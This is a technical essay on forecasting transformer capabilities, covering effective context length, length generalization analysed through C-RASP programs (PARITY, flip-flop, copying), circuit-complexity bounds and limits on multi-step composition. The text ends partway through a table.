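A model's effective context length is the longest input on which it still reaches a chosen accuracy. Unlike the advertised context window, it depends heavily on the task. One of Hu and colleagues' models combines HiLS with a learned adjustment for distance. At 90% accuracy, its effective length is 512K tokens for finding a single needle and 16K for finding the right needle among several. It has no effective length for following a chain of variables, since it reached only 81% even at 8K. Any of these figures could serve as the model's "real" context length, although the largest is 32 times the next.

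Needle tests in particular can overstate how well a model reads long contexts. Gollapudi and colleagues also tested MSA-4B, which was trained for contexts of several million tokens and had scored almost perfectly on RULER's needle tests. On MS MARCO, its accuracy fell from 93.8% with 500 documents to 42.2% with 2,500 and 16.0% with 10,000. The conventional search model, with about a seventh of the parameters, was more accurate at the largest size.

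These measurements come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, so they do not show where the largest commercial models reach their limits. They do show that a useful forecast has to specify the task, the input length and the success rate, as in "finds one of 500 similar records in 200,000 tokens at least 90% of the time." "Reads a million tokens" is too vague to test. To test the more specific forecast, an evaluator should keep the records the same and change only the amount of unrelated text around them. Otherwise, as with the search questions, the evaluator may mistake the effect of a harder task for a shorter reach.

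## Predicting which tasks fail on longer inputs

Models fail at some tasks on longer inputs even when they can still read every token. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150. On the longer strings, the models could identify the most common symbol but could not tell whether the number of 1s was even. Both answers depend only on how often each symbol occurs, so length alone does not explain the difference.

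A forecaster can often predict such differences on paper, using the small programming language C-RASP:

1. State the task as a question about a string of symbols.
2. Try to write a C-RASP program that answers it for strings of every length.
3. If a short program exists, predict length generalization, meaning that a transformer trained on short inputs will also get longer ones right.
4. If not, try to prove that no program exists, usually by showing that the task contains another task already known to have none. If the proof works, predict failure on longer inputs.
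5. If neither attempt succeeds, make no forecast.

The idea goes back to the RASP-L conjecture, which Zhou and colleagues published in 2024. RASP is a language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed in 2021 to describe what transformers compute, and RASP-L is a version that restricts how programs may use positions. Zhou and colleagues conjectured that transformers tend to generalize to longer inputs on exactly the tasks that simple RASP-L programs solve. Their experiments supported the conjecture, but they did not prove it. RASP-L also lacked a complete definition, which made it hard to prove that no program could solve a given task. C-RASP has an exact definition, and *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) calls it the standard formalism for studying the kind of transformer usually used to generate text.

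### Writing a task as a program

A C-RASP program is a list of lines. Each line computes a true/false value or a whole number at every position *i* of the string, and may use the results of earlier lines.

| Operation | Value at position *i* |
|---|---|
| Symbol test | True if the symbol at *i* is, for example, "a" |
| Not, and | Combines earlier true-or-false lines |
| Position test | True at positions that fit a repeating pattern, such as every second one |
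| Count | The number of positions up to *i* where an earlier line is true |
| Local count | The same, but only within a fixed distance of *i* |
| Add, subtract, constant 1 | Arithmetic on counts |
| Choose | One count if an earlier line is true, another if it is false |
| Compare | True if one count is no larger than another |

A C-RASP program's answer is the value of its last true-or-false line at the last position of the input. C-RASP has no loops, no division with remainder, and no instruction for finding the most recent position where a condition was true.

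Huang and colleagues give a five-line program that checks whether a string of a's and b's contains "ab":

1. A(i) = number of a's at position i − 1
2. P(i) = true if A(i) ≥ 1
3. Q(i) = true if the symbol at i is "b" and P(i) is true
4. C(i) = number of positions up to i where Q is true
5. L(i) = true if C(i) ≥ 1

On the string "baaba", the lines take these values:

| Line | b | a | a | b | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
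| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| P | false | false | true | true | false |
| Q | false | false | false | true | false |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| L | false | false | false | true | true |

The last entry is true, so the program accepts the string. It would work just as well on a million symbols, because none of its lines refers to the length.

A transformer can carry out each operation. An attention head that gives equal weight to every position so far can average a value that is 1 where a line is true and 0 elsewhere, which gives the count divided by the number of positions. Two such fractions at the same position have the same denominator, so the next part of the layer can compare the counts by comparing the fractions. A local count requires a positional encoding because the head must attend to a position at a fixed distance.

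A program for majority takes three lines, which count the 1s, count the 0s, and compare the counts. This is consistent with the theorem that transformers with constant precision cannot compute majority at every length, because Huang and colleagues fix the precision of only the weights and attention scores, and let the model's other internal numbers have more digits as the input grows.

Some tasks can be written as a program only if the program can use positions. For example, a program that checks whether a string of a's has even length needs the position test for every second position. The forecast for such a task therefore depends on whether the model has a positional encoding.

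### PARITY and flip-flop

PARITY is the task of deciding whether the number of a's in a string of a's and b's is even. C-RASP can count the a's, but it can only compare the count with other counts and fixed numbers. A two-step proof shows that no C-RASP program solves PARITY.

On strings made only of a's, each comparison in a program without positional operations becomes a linear inequality in the string's length once the string is long enough. Beyond some length, each inequality stays true or stays false, so the program gives the same answer for every longer string, while the correct answer alternates as the length increases.

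In a string of only a's, positional operations can determine whether the count is even, because the last position is even exactly when the count is. They no longer help if we put b's between the a's so that the distance from one a to the next is a multiple of the length of every repeating pattern in the program and longer than the reach of every local count. The positional operations then can't distinguish one a from another.

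A transformer can nevertheless compute PARITY. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) construct a four-layer transformer that does so with ordinary softmax attention and a positional encoding that does not depend on the input's length. They also prove that one layer is not enough. Changing any one of an input's *n* symbols changes the correct answer, but on an average input, the number of single-symbol changes that alter a one-layer transformer's answer grows only about as fast as √n, ignoring logarithmic factors. So when a model with four or more layers fails at PARITY, it is probably because training did not find a solution, rather than because the architecture rules one out.

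In the flip-flop task, the input is a string of a's, b's and e's. Each "a" or "b" writes a value, "e" changes nothing, and the task is to determine whether the last value written was "b". A person would read backwards to the first letter that isn't an "e", but C-RASP has no instruction for this. Total counts aren't enough, because "abe" and "bae" contain the same letters but have different answers. A local count can work if only a few e's follow the last value written, but not if there can be any number of them.

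More elaborate counting doesn't help either. Huang and colleagues show that adding a few lines to any flip-flop program would make it detect two b's with only e's between them. They extend a 2008 proof by Andreas Krebs to show that even a more powerful counting logic cannot detect this pattern. Flip-flop shows how misleading intuition can be here, because a machine with two states solves it.

### Copying and the limit on what the first half can pass on

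Copying a string is easy if no symbol occurs twice. The model finds the earlier occurrence of the symbol it has just written and outputs the symbol that followed it. If symbols repeat, there are several earlier occurrences, followed by different symbols. Matching the last two or three symbols helps only until a longer passage repeats.

Huang and colleagues use an argument about communication to prove that no program can copy arbitrary strings. Suppose Alice sees the first *N* symbols of an input and Bob sees the last *N*. Bob wants to work out everything the model computes at his positions, with Alice sending him as little as possible.

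1. Bob's positions can attend to Alice's, so he needs to know what each head would collect from her half.
2. Because of rounding, only a limited number of different keys matter. Alice sorts her positions into groups with the same key. The number of groups depends on the model but not on *N*, because positional information either reaches only a short distance or follows a repeating pattern.
3. For a given query, every position in a group gets the same attention weight. Bob therefore needs only the size of each group and the sum of its values, and each of these takes roughly log N bits.
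4. Alice repeats this for every head and layer. The total is C · log₂ N bits, where *C* is fixed for the model.

To copy the first half, however, Bob needs all of it, which takes *N* bits if there are two possible symbols. Suppose *C* is 20. For *N* = 100, the message can hold about 133 bits, which is enough. For *N* = 1,000, it can hold only about 200 bits, so many different first halves must produce the same message, and Bob cannot tell which one to copy. By this argument, copying will fail beyond some length but may succeed below it.

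Addition and multiplication fail for the same reason, since adding zero to a number or multiplying it by one amounts to copying it.

The argument does not explain why PARITY or flip-flop is hard. For PARITY, as Kozachinskiy and colleagues point out, Alice needs to send only one bit, to say whether her half contains an even number of a's. For flip-flop, she sends the last value written. These tasks therefore need their own proofs.

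### The guarantee and its assumptions

Huang and colleagues prove a theorem about an idealized form of training. For each length *n*, the learner considers transformers with a context window of *n* and picks one that is correct on every input up to length n/2 and is nearly as simple as possible. A simple transformer has few layers and heads, small weights, low precision, and little attention that depends only on the positions of distant tokens. If the task has a C-RASP program, then for every *n* above some length N₀, the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs up to length *n*, twice the maximum length it learned from.

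The proof works by elimination. The preference for simplicity leaves only finitely many algorithms. Each incorrect one fails at some input length, so once the training inputs are long enough, only correct algorithms remain.

Real training differs from this in several ways:

- The idealized learner sees every input up to length n/2 and fits them all perfectly. Real training uses a sample and adjusts the weights in small steps.
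- The theorem covers models with learned absolute positional encodings, meaning one vector per position, or with none. It does not cover RoPE or ALiBi.
- Attention scores grow with the logarithm of the input length, which counteracts the thinning of attention.
- The theorem gives no value for N₀.

The guarantee of success applies to tasks that have a C-RASP program, and the lack of a program is weaker evidence of failure. Huang and colleagues prove a partial converse for "limit transformers", idealized models that work at every length. If no limit transformer can perform a task, the learner will keep failing when test inputs are long enough compared with training inputs. The communication argument shows that this result applies to copying and addition. The proofs for PARITY and flip-flop cover only C-RASP, and limit transformers may be able to do more than C-RASP, so predicting failure on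 those two tasks depends on experiments.

### How well the forecasts did

Huang and colleagues tested eight algorithmic tasks. They trained on inputs up to length 50, chose model settings that worked well up to length 100, and measured length generalization on lengths 101 to 150. An answer counted as correct only if every step of the output was right. The table also shows whether each task belongs to AC⁰, the circuit class that limits what constant-precision transformers can compute.

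| Task | Program without positions | Program with positions | In AC⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of two symbols | Yes | Yes | No |
| Most common of 26 symbols | Yes | Yes | No |
| Three interleaved majorities | None found | Yes | No |
| Sorting | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copying without repeats | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copying with repeats | No | No | Yes |
| PARITY | No | No | No |
| Addition | No | No | Yes |

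The results matched the program columns. For example, models with a positional encoding could still copy text without repeated tokens when inputs got longer, but models without one could not. Circuit complexity would have been a poor guide, because models failed on addition, which is in AC⁰, and succeeded on majority, which is outside it.

They also tested 17 regular languages, sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize. They found programs for 13 and proved that the other four have none. Transformers generalized on the 13 and failed on the four. Dot-depth, a standard measure of a regular language's complexity, was a worse predictor, since transformers succeeded on one language of depth 12 and failed on flip-flop, which has depth 2.

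These are good results, but 17 languages is a small sample, and always predicting success would have been right for 13 of them. Earlier researchers had already reported how transformers did on this set, so the theory partly explains known results instead of forecasting new ones.

Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*. They trained models without positional encodings on 125 regular languages, again up to length 50, and tested them up to length 500. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect well beyond the training length for languages with a program, but usually collapsed soon after it for the others. For each language, they chose the model settings that did best on the longest strings and plotted the best of up to five successful training runs. The failures are convincing because even the best runs failed, but an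 ordinary run may do worse than the successes they plotted.

Their main result is an algorithm that decides whether a given regular language has a C-RASP program without positional operations, which replaces the search for such a program. The algorithm starts from the syntactic monoid, the set of all the different effects that a string can have on the machine's state, and tries to build it from simple integer counters. The running time is polynomial in the size of the monoid, which can be much larger than the machine.

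Such an algorithm is useful because it is hard to guess whether a language has a program. Strings made from the blocks "ab" and "bbaa" look much like strings made from "ab" and "aabb", but only the first language has a program, and transformers generalized only on that one. In both languages, a program can track the number of a's minus the number of b's. In the first, comparing how often each letter occurs at each value of this difference identifies any illegal string. In the second, the legal string "aabbaabb" and the illegal string "abaababb" give exactly the same counts. The algebra shows that even more complicated counting cannot separate legal from illegal strings at every length.

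### How long the training inputs must be

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no algorithm can take a limit on program size and compute N₀, the length of training strings needed for perfect learning. This holds even for programs with only two nested levels of counting.

The proof is by contradiction. If such an algorithm existed, we could check whether two programs always agree by testing them on every string up to the length it computes. We could also check whether a program ever accepts anything. But for any equation in whole numbers, such as x · y = z, we can write a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if the numbers of x's, y's and z's in it solve the equation. The algorithm would therefore let us decide whether any given equation of this kind has a solution, which mathematicians have proved no algorithm can do.

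This is a worst-case result, and particular tasks can be much easier. For programs with one level of counting, which include majority, earlier work by Chen, Ma and Li gives a bound that is polynomial in the largest number in the program.

There is also a bound for C-RASP₊, a fragment in which programs may compare a sum of counts with a fixed number but not with another count, so they cannot express majority. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that this fragment has the same expressive power as transformers with fixed precision throughout, and that training strings of length exponential in the size of the program are sufficient and sometimes necessary. The length can be exponential because the fixed numbers are written in binary. For example, the condition "at least 1,000,000 a's" takes about 20 binary digits to write, but no string shorter than a million symbols satisfies it.

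### The puzzle of capped PARITY

The rule "a program exists, so the model will generalize" has an awkward consequence. Suppose we cap PARITY by accepting only strings with an even number of a's and no more than 50 of them. This version has a program, because one can list the allowed counts:

number of a's = 0, or 2, or 4, …, or 50

The rule therefore predicts success. But *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that transformers fail on capped PARITY too, even with caps as low as 50.

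They explain this by the size of the program. They prove that for C-RASP₊, and for programs with one level of counting, the number of training strings needed is at most exponential in the program's size, whereas the previous bound was doubly exponential. They get the better bound by describing strings in compressed form, such as "a, repeated 1,000,000 times". If two programs differ, they differ on some string with a short description of this kind, and there are only exponentially many short descriptions.

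For PARITY capped at *k*, the listed program grows in proportion to *k*, so the bound is exponential in *k*. Zetzsche and colleagues compare this with checking whether a string has more than *k* a's. The program for this task contains only the number *k*, which takes about log *k* digits, so the bound is polynomial in *k*. In their experiments, models generalized almost perfectly on the threshold task but failed on capped PARITY at moderate values of *k*.

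The explanation is plausible but incomplete. An upper bound gives a number of examples that is enough to learn a task, so a task with a huge bound may still be easy to learn. Predicting that capped PARITY will fail would require a lower bound on the number of examples needed, given how transformers actually learn. Still, the forecast should account for program size, as Zhou and colleagues did when they limited their conjecture to simple programs.

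### Checking plans

The method also works on tasks closer to practical use. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies models that receive a starting state, a list of actions and a goal, and must decide whether the plan is valid. A plan is valid if each action is possible when its turn comes and the plan reaches the goal.

One of their examples involves adding colored balls to a bag and removing them. Suppose the rules allow adding a color only if it is absent and removing it only if it is present. Then counting is enough to tell whether red is in the bag:

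red in the bag = red at the start + additions − removals

If the bag starts without red and the plan adds red, removes it and adds it again, the result is 0 + 2 − 1 = 1, so red is in the bag. Sarrof and colleagues call a planning problem "well-formed" if every effect of an action changes something, and they prove that a program exists that checks plans for such problems. Such a program also exists if actions can make facts true but never false.

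Now suppose adding a color already in the bag is legal but does nothing. If the plan adds red twice and then removes it, the formula still gives 0 + 2 − 1 = 1, but the bag contains no red. The model has to find the last action that affected red, which is the flip-flop task. Tracking actions whose effect depends on the current state can be as hard as PARITY. In the puzzle Lights Out, pressing a light toggles it and its neighbors, so a light's final state depends on whether the total number of presses on it and its neighbors is odd or even.

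Longer plans may also involve more objects than the model saw in training. C-RASP cannot describe such plans because its set of symbols is fixed. Sarrof and colleagues therefore extend it to C*-RASP, which can also check whether two positions refer to the same object, and prove a similar guarantee for it.

Small models with the GPT-2 architecture were trained on plans of 11 to 100 actions and tested on plans of up to 200. On the well-formed versions, the models stayed accurate on longer plans. On the version with redundant additions and removals, accuracy fell as plans grew longer. On ordinary Lights Out, the models did no better than chance, even though the number of lights never changed.

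The models generalized perfectly after Lights Out was rewritten so that each action also states which of the affected lights were on before the press. Pressing a corner light, for example, becomes eight different actions. Whoever writes the plan now has to know the state of the lights at each step. The model only has to check that the descriptions of the lights are consistent, which it can do by counting.

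Sarrof and colleagues report that for 70% of the domains in a 2023 planning competition for learning systems, the official generators produce only well-formed problems. The claim that transformers cannot check long plans is therefore too broad, and a forecaster needs to look at the rules of each problem.

### Tasks without a formal definition

Most real tasks are not problems about strings of a's and b's, but they may contain a step that works like one. A forecaster can look for that step by ignoring the task's wording and identifying what the model has to keep track of as the input grows.

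| Question | Underlying task | Forecast for longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Did more reviewers vote to accept than to reject? | Comparing two counts | Likely to generalize |
| Does an error come directly after a restart in this log? | Contains "ab" | Likely to generalize |
| Is the account locked, if some lock and unlock requests were redundant? | Flip-flop | Likely to fail |
| Is the lamp on after this series of button presses? | PARITY | Likely to fail |
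| Reproduce this table, which has many identical rows | Copying with repeats | Likely to fail |

Such an analysis can identify the risky part of a task and suggest a safer format. For example, if a log records "locked" or "unlocked" after every request, the model can read the answer from the last entry instead of searching for the last request that mentioned the lock. For copying tasks, the forecaster can measure the longest repeated passage, because a model that finds its place by matching recent text can lose its place there.

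The analysis cannot show at what length a model will start to fail. Strictly, it can't even show that a real task has no program, because real inputs have a maximum length and every task with such a limit has some program, if only an enormous one that lists the accepted strings. In practice, it matters whether the program stays short. For example, working out whether a lamp is on is an easy case of capped PARITY if nobody presses the switch more than four times, but not if there are two hundred presses. Failing to find a short program is weak evidence that none exists, since the forecaster may have overlooked one. An argument that the task contains PARITY, flip-flop or copying is stronger evidence, provided that the difficult cases occur in the inputs the model will receive.

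A forecast of success needs even more caution. Even if a program exists for the underlying task, the model may not recognize an unusually phrased lock request. RoPE can also make a model's accuracy collapse just beyond its training length, whatever the task. The experiments described here used small models trained on a single task, so separate tests are needed to see whether large pretrained models follow the same pattern. All of these forecasts are for answers given without written steps, because noting the current state after each event makes the task easier for the model.

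An evaluator can check the diagnosis by varying one quantity at a time. For a suspected PARITY task, the evaluator keeps the text length fixed and changes the number of switches. For flip-flop, the evaluator keeps the number of writes fixed and moves the last write further from the end. If errors increase with text length but not with the number of switches or the distance from the last write to the end, the cause is probably the model's reach rather than the task's structure.

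## Predicting how many steps a model can combine internally

Even a short prompt can ask a question that takes several steps in a fixed order. Suppose a prompt lists people's mothers, then people's jobs, and asks for the job of John's mother. The model must identify John's mother as Helen before it can look up Helen's job. Theorists call this function composition. A function *g* gives a person's mother, a function *f* gives a person's job, and the answer is f(g(John)).

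A model that is allowed to write before it answers can write the result of the first lookup, "Helen", and look her up in a later pass. If the first token has to be the answer, both lookups must happen in one pass. Each layer processes all positions at the same time, using the previous layer's output, so no position can use a result that another position computes in the same layer. In gpt-oss-120b, a chain of dependent operations can therefore pass through at most 36 layers before the first output token.

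A model can sometimes fit many steps into a few layers, and training may leave it unable to combine even two, so the limit may be higher or lower than 36 steps.

### Why fixed depth means TC⁰

Like a model's sequential computation, a circuit's depth counts dependent steps. A TC⁰ circuit consists of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, where a majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. A gate may have any number of inputs, and the number of gates may grow polynomially with the input length *n*. But the depth, the longest path from an input to the output, must stay the same for every *n*.

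Kolaitis and Sengupta outline why a transformer with a fixed number of layers and about log *n* bits per number fits inside this class. The proof builds a block of gates for each operation in a layer and stacks the blocks:

1. Multiplying or exponentiating such small numbers is easy. A number with 3 log₂ n bits has only n³ possible values, so a circuit can hold every answer in a table of polynomial size and read it with a few levels of gates.
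2. Averaging the values is harder, because it means adding up to *n* numbers. AND, OR and NOT gates cannot do this in constant depth, but majority gates can.
3. If one layer takes *c* levels of gates, *L* layers take c · L. Neither number depends on *n*, so the depth is constant.

This bound is essentially tight. If the width may grow polynomially with the input, transformers of this kind can compute everything in TC⁰.

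The table separates theorems about a single pass from claims that depend on conjectures.

| Claim about one pass, for inputs of every length | Status |
|---|---|
| With constant precision, a transformer cannot compute majority | Proved |
| With logarithmic precision, it stays within TC⁰ | Proved |
| It cannot track shuffles of five objects | Holds if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| It cannot tell whether allowed steps lead from a start to a goal | Holds if L ≠ NL |
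| It cannot evaluate every logic circuit | Holds if L ≠ P |

NC¹ contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with depth proportional to log *n*. L contains the problems that a program can solve with about log *n* bits of working memory, and NL contains those it could solve with the same memory if it could guess steps and always guessed right. P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time.

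The last two rows come from *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024). The paper observes that a program can compute a transformer's output with very little memory by recomputing the vectors of earlier layers when needed instead of storing them. A transformer therefore cannot solve a problem that needs more memory than this.

Researchers are far from proving such separations. Even for circuits with only two levels of threshold gates, which generalize majority gates, the best results for a decade ruled out only those with fewer than about *n*² gates. *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* (Chen, Tal and Wang, 2026) improved on that record. Widely accepted conjectures can also be false. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), Scott Aaronson mentioned that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently refuted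 the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how long any algorithm must take to solve certain hard search problems. The refutation does not settle anything about TC⁰, but it is a good reason to name the conjecture a forecast relies on.

### Following shuffled objects

The standard example of a predicted failure is state tracking, such as following a ball under shuffled cups. Suppose the ball starts at position 1. If someone swaps the cups at positions 1 and 2, then those at positions 2 and 3, the ball ends at position 3. If the swaps happen in the opposite order, it ends at position 2. The order of the swaps matters, so counting them is not enough.

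The difficulty also depends on the number of objects being shuffled. By a classical theorem, combining a long list of shuffles of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹, while TC⁰ circuits can combine shuffles of four or fewer. So if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, every transformer with a fixed number of layers fails on five objects beyond some length. The same would apply to any task that contains these shuffles, such as tracking who holds which of five items after many exchanges.

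This argument does not say what that length is, and it may be very long. Two shuffles in a row amount to a single shuffle, so a model can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs:

8 shuffles → 4 → 2 → 1

Combined in pairs, eight shuffles take three rounds instead of eight steps, and *k* shuffles take about log₂ k rounds. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, cite earlier work that uses logarithmic depth this way to simulate any machine with a fixed number of states. Seventeen rounds would cover gpt-oss's whole context window of 131,072 tokens, even if every token were a shuffle, and the model has 18 full-attention layers and 18 local ones. Its depth alone is therefore a poor reason to predict that it will lose track after 30 swaps. If it does, the more likely explanation is that the model did not learn the pairing method, or anything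 as good, in training.

### One layer and two lookups

Peng and colleagues give a numerical bound for a single attention layer. Like the argument about copying, the bound is based on how much information attention can carry from one part of the prompt to another.

Suppose the prompt contains *n* sentences that define *g* ("the mother of John is Helen"), *n* sentences that define *f* ("Helen is a doctor"), and a question about *x* (John). Three people each hold one part of the prompt. Faye has the sentences for *f*, Grace has those for *g*, and Xavier has the question. Faye and Grace may send messages to Xavier but not to each other.

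1. The proof lets Grace send as much as she likes, so Xavier can learn g(x) for free. This leaves a problem between two people, Faye and Xavier.
2. Faye does not know g(x), so she does not know which entry of *f* Xavier needs. Her message has to work for all of them.
3. There are nⁿ possible functions *f*, and describing one takes n log₂ n bits. If Faye sends fewer, two different functions must produce the same message. They give different answers for at least one person, and if g(x) is that person, Xavier cannot know which answer is right.
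4. An attention layer would give Faye a cheap message. The output of a head at Xavier's position is a weighted average, which splits into parts:

   output = (F + G + X) / (F′ + G′ + X′)

*F* is the weighted sum of the values at Faye's positions, and F′ is the sum of their weights. The other letters stand for the same sums over Grace's and Xavier's positions. *F* consists of *d* numbers and F′ is one number, so with *p* bits per number and *H* heads, Faye sends H(d + 1)p bits. Xavier can then compute the layer's answer.

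If the layer always answered correctly, this message would have to contain at least n log₂ n bits. A layer therefore cannot be reliable when

H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

Peng and colleagues also bound the error rate for random functions. If *R* is the difference between the two sides, the layer answers wrongly with a probability of at least

R / (3n log₂ n)

For example, if a layer has 64 heads, 64 numbers per head (both as in gpt-oss-120b) and 16 bits per number, the left-hand side is 64 × 65 × 16 = 66,560 bits.

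| People in each list (*n*) | Bits needed (n log₂ n) | Guaranteed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 61,439 | None |
| 5,500 | 68,339 | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 132,877 | 16.6% |
| 100,000 | 1,660,964 | 32.0% |

The guarantee starts at about 5,400 people and never exceeds one third. At only six tokens per sentence, two lists of 10,000 people would take 120,000 tokens, which nearly fills the context window.

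A real layer probably fails much earlier than the bound implies. The proof lets Faye and Grace encode their sentences however they like, whereas attention can only send weighted sums. Peng and colleagues point out that such proofs tend to overestimate what a model can do. But the bound also assumes that *f* is random. If nearly everyone on the list is a doctor, Faye needs far fewer bits.

The proof depends little on the function *g*. The task is hard because a position has to send its query before it has the name it needs to look up. Peng and colleagues note that even a single lookup can fail for this reason if the position that has to produce the answer does not contain the name in the question. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) extends the argument to a single state-space layer, which keeps a running summary of the text, so the weakness is not specific to softmax attention.

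### Several layers, and how many steps fit in them

With a second layer, a position can send a new query after it has received the information about Helen. Each extra layer can add far more than one lookup.

Sanford and colleagues study a task they call *k*-hop induction. One hop means finding the last earlier occurrence of the current symbol and moving to the symbol after it. In the string "baebcabebdea", the last "a" before the final one is followed by "b", so one hop from the final "a" leads to that "b". The last "b" before that one is followed by "c", so two hops lead to "c".

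A model doesn't have to make these hops one at a time. Every position can work out its own first hop in parallel. In the next layer, each position reads the result stored where its hop landed, which gives it two hops. The layer after that gives four, then eight. Sanford and colleagues prove that a narrow transformer with one head per layer can do *k* hops with this many layers:

layers = ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2

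Six layers are enough for 16 hops. By this formula, the 18 full-attention layers of gpt-oss would be enough for 65,536 hops. If another conjecture holds, the number of layers needed for a long chain of *k* hops cannot grow much more slowly than log *k*. The conjecture is that many computers with small memories need about log *N* rounds of messages to tell one ring of *N* points from two rings of *N*/2 points each.

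Doubling works only if each position can work out its part of the chain before the question arrives. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) presents a task that prevents this. For example, a prompt might contain a series of tables, each listing several relations for every person, such as their landlord, doctor and cousin. The relation to follow at each step is given only at the end of the prompt, and the tables come in reverse order, with the one for the last step first. Because of the mask, the positions that hold the tables have no access to the starting person or the relations to follow. They could compute an answer for every combination of relations, but the number of combinations multiplies with each step.

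Chen and colleagues prove that a model with *L* layers cannot do *L* such steps when

H · d · p ≤ n^(1/16^L)

where *n* is now the length of the prompt. The proof goes through the model layer by layer. After each layer, it finds a large set of different tables that all look the same from the later positions. If such a set still exists after the last layer, the model gives one answer where the tables require different ones. The theorem does not depend on any conjecture, and Chen and colleagues describe it as the first such result for transformers with several layers. One more layer makes the task easy for a small model. Without the mask, about log *L* layers would do, because every position could then see the question.

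The hard inputs may have to be enormous, however. Solving the inequality for *n* gives

n ≥ (H · d · p)^(16^L)

In the example layer, H · d · p is 64 × 64 × 16 = 65,536, or 2¹⁶.

| Layers | Prompt length at which the theorem applies |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2²⁵⁶ tokens, about 10⁷⁷ |
| 2 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ tokens, about 10¹²³³ |
| 36 | A number with about 10⁴⁴ digits |

No prompt will ever be this long, so the theorem does not predict whether a model with dozens of layers will fail or succeed on shorter prompts. For one layer, Peng and colleagues' more specialized argument starts to apply at about 5,400 people, so much of the length the theorem requires probably comes from the method of proof. The theorem still gives forecasters a reason to check whether a question lets the model prepare the chain in advance. The model can do this for "Who is at the top of Ann's chain of managers?" because each employee's position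 can find its own manager's manager. It can't do this if the question comes after all the facts and names a different relation for each step. Putting that question before the facts should make it easier, since each fact's position can then attend to it.

### Linear layers add little depth for this task

Many recent models mix full and linear attention, which raises the question of whether the linear layers count towards the number of steps. In *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention*, Ye, He and colleagues (2026) extend the proof to these hybrid models. They show that *L* − 1 full-attention layers, each followed by 2^(3*L*²) linear layers, cannot do *L* steps of Chen and colleagues' task if the prompt is long enough. For two steps, one full-attention layer followed by 4,096 linear layers fails on long enough prompts, while three full-attention layers are enough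 without any linear ones.

The proof covers most current designs, including Mamba and Gated DeltaNet, because it assumes only that a state of limited size passes from each token to the next. A linear layer can send only that small state past any point in the text, and even thousands of such layers cannot carry a large table past that point.

The theorem compares L − 1 with L + 1 full-attention layers, so it shows that thousands of linear layers cannot replace two full-attention layers but leaves open whether they could replace one. The sequence lengths are again unrealistic, about 10⁴⁹³² tokens for two steps with the example layer. Ye and colleagues call the task theoretical and say that what it implies has to be confirmed in practice.

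Sanford and colleagues also show that recurrent models without full attention, including Mamba, need either at least *k* layers for *k* hops or a width of roughly N/k⁶, where *N* is the length of the text. Recurrent layers cannot use the doubling method efficiently because they have no direct access to what was stored at earlier positions. For a hybrid such as AliceAI, which has three summary layers for each full-attention layer, it therefore seems sensible to count mainly the full-attention layers when comparing how many lookups over a long text two models might chain. This rule of thumb does not follow from the theorems.

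### What trained models do

Sanford and colleagues also tested whether transformers learn the doubling method in training. They trained models with 2 to 6 layers and up to 5 million parameters on strings of 100 symbols, with 0 to 16 hops. The four-layer model did well up to 4 hops, the five-layer model up to 8, and the six-layer model up to 16, so each extra layer doubled the number of hops, as the formula predicts. The attention patterns also resembled the steps of the construction. The forecast from depth was right here about what the model can express, what it learns in training and what it does.

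But these models were trained on a single task and had all the information they needed in the input. Large language models have many more layers, yet they have often failed on much shorter chains. In 2023, Dziri and colleagues reported that accuracy on multi-digit multiplication and logic puzzles fell quickly as the number of steps grew. Chen and colleagues offer their theorem as a theoretical justification for such failures, and Peng and colleagues write that their conditional results do much to explain them.

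The theorems are weak evidence for either explanation. Chen and colleagues' bound applies only to impossibly long prompts. Multiplying two integers is in TC⁰, so the circuit bound does not rule it out. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that logarithmic memory is enough for chains of fewer than about log *N* steps, which is 17 for a prompt that fills gpt-oss's window. Errors on short chains therefore probably come from what the models learned.

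*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* tested three open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on code in which each line sets a variable to a constant. The models had to state the final values without any written reasoning. This only requires finding the last line that changes each variable, which makes it the flip-flop problem rather than a chain. Errors could still easily be mistaken for a depth limit, because the code looks like a long series of steps. All three models did much better when comments gave the old and new value at each change, such as "node_b: 1 -> 0". The number of layers was the same in both versions, so depth could not have caused the original errors.

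Two further explanations are possible when the facts are in the model's memory instead of the prompt, as in "Where was the author of this book born?"

The model may store a fact in layers that run before the fact is needed. Suppose the weights that link authors to their birthplaces are mainly in layers 10 to 20 of a 36-layer model, and the model identifies the author only at layer 25. Eleven layers remain, but those that could supply the birthplace have already run. A second copy of the fact in a later layer would solve this, but adding layers alone might not. The problem largely disappears when the facts are in the prompt, because later layers can still attend to them.

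A shortcut can instead make a model look better than it is. If the book's title often appears near the name of a city in the training text, the model can name that city without identifying the author. A correct answer reached this way doesn't show whether the model can combine two facts.

These explanations predict different results, so an evaluator can separate them.

| Suspected cause | Expected result |
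|---|---|
| Too few layers | Accuracy falls as dependent steps increase, even with all the facts in the prompt; deeper models of the same kind get further |
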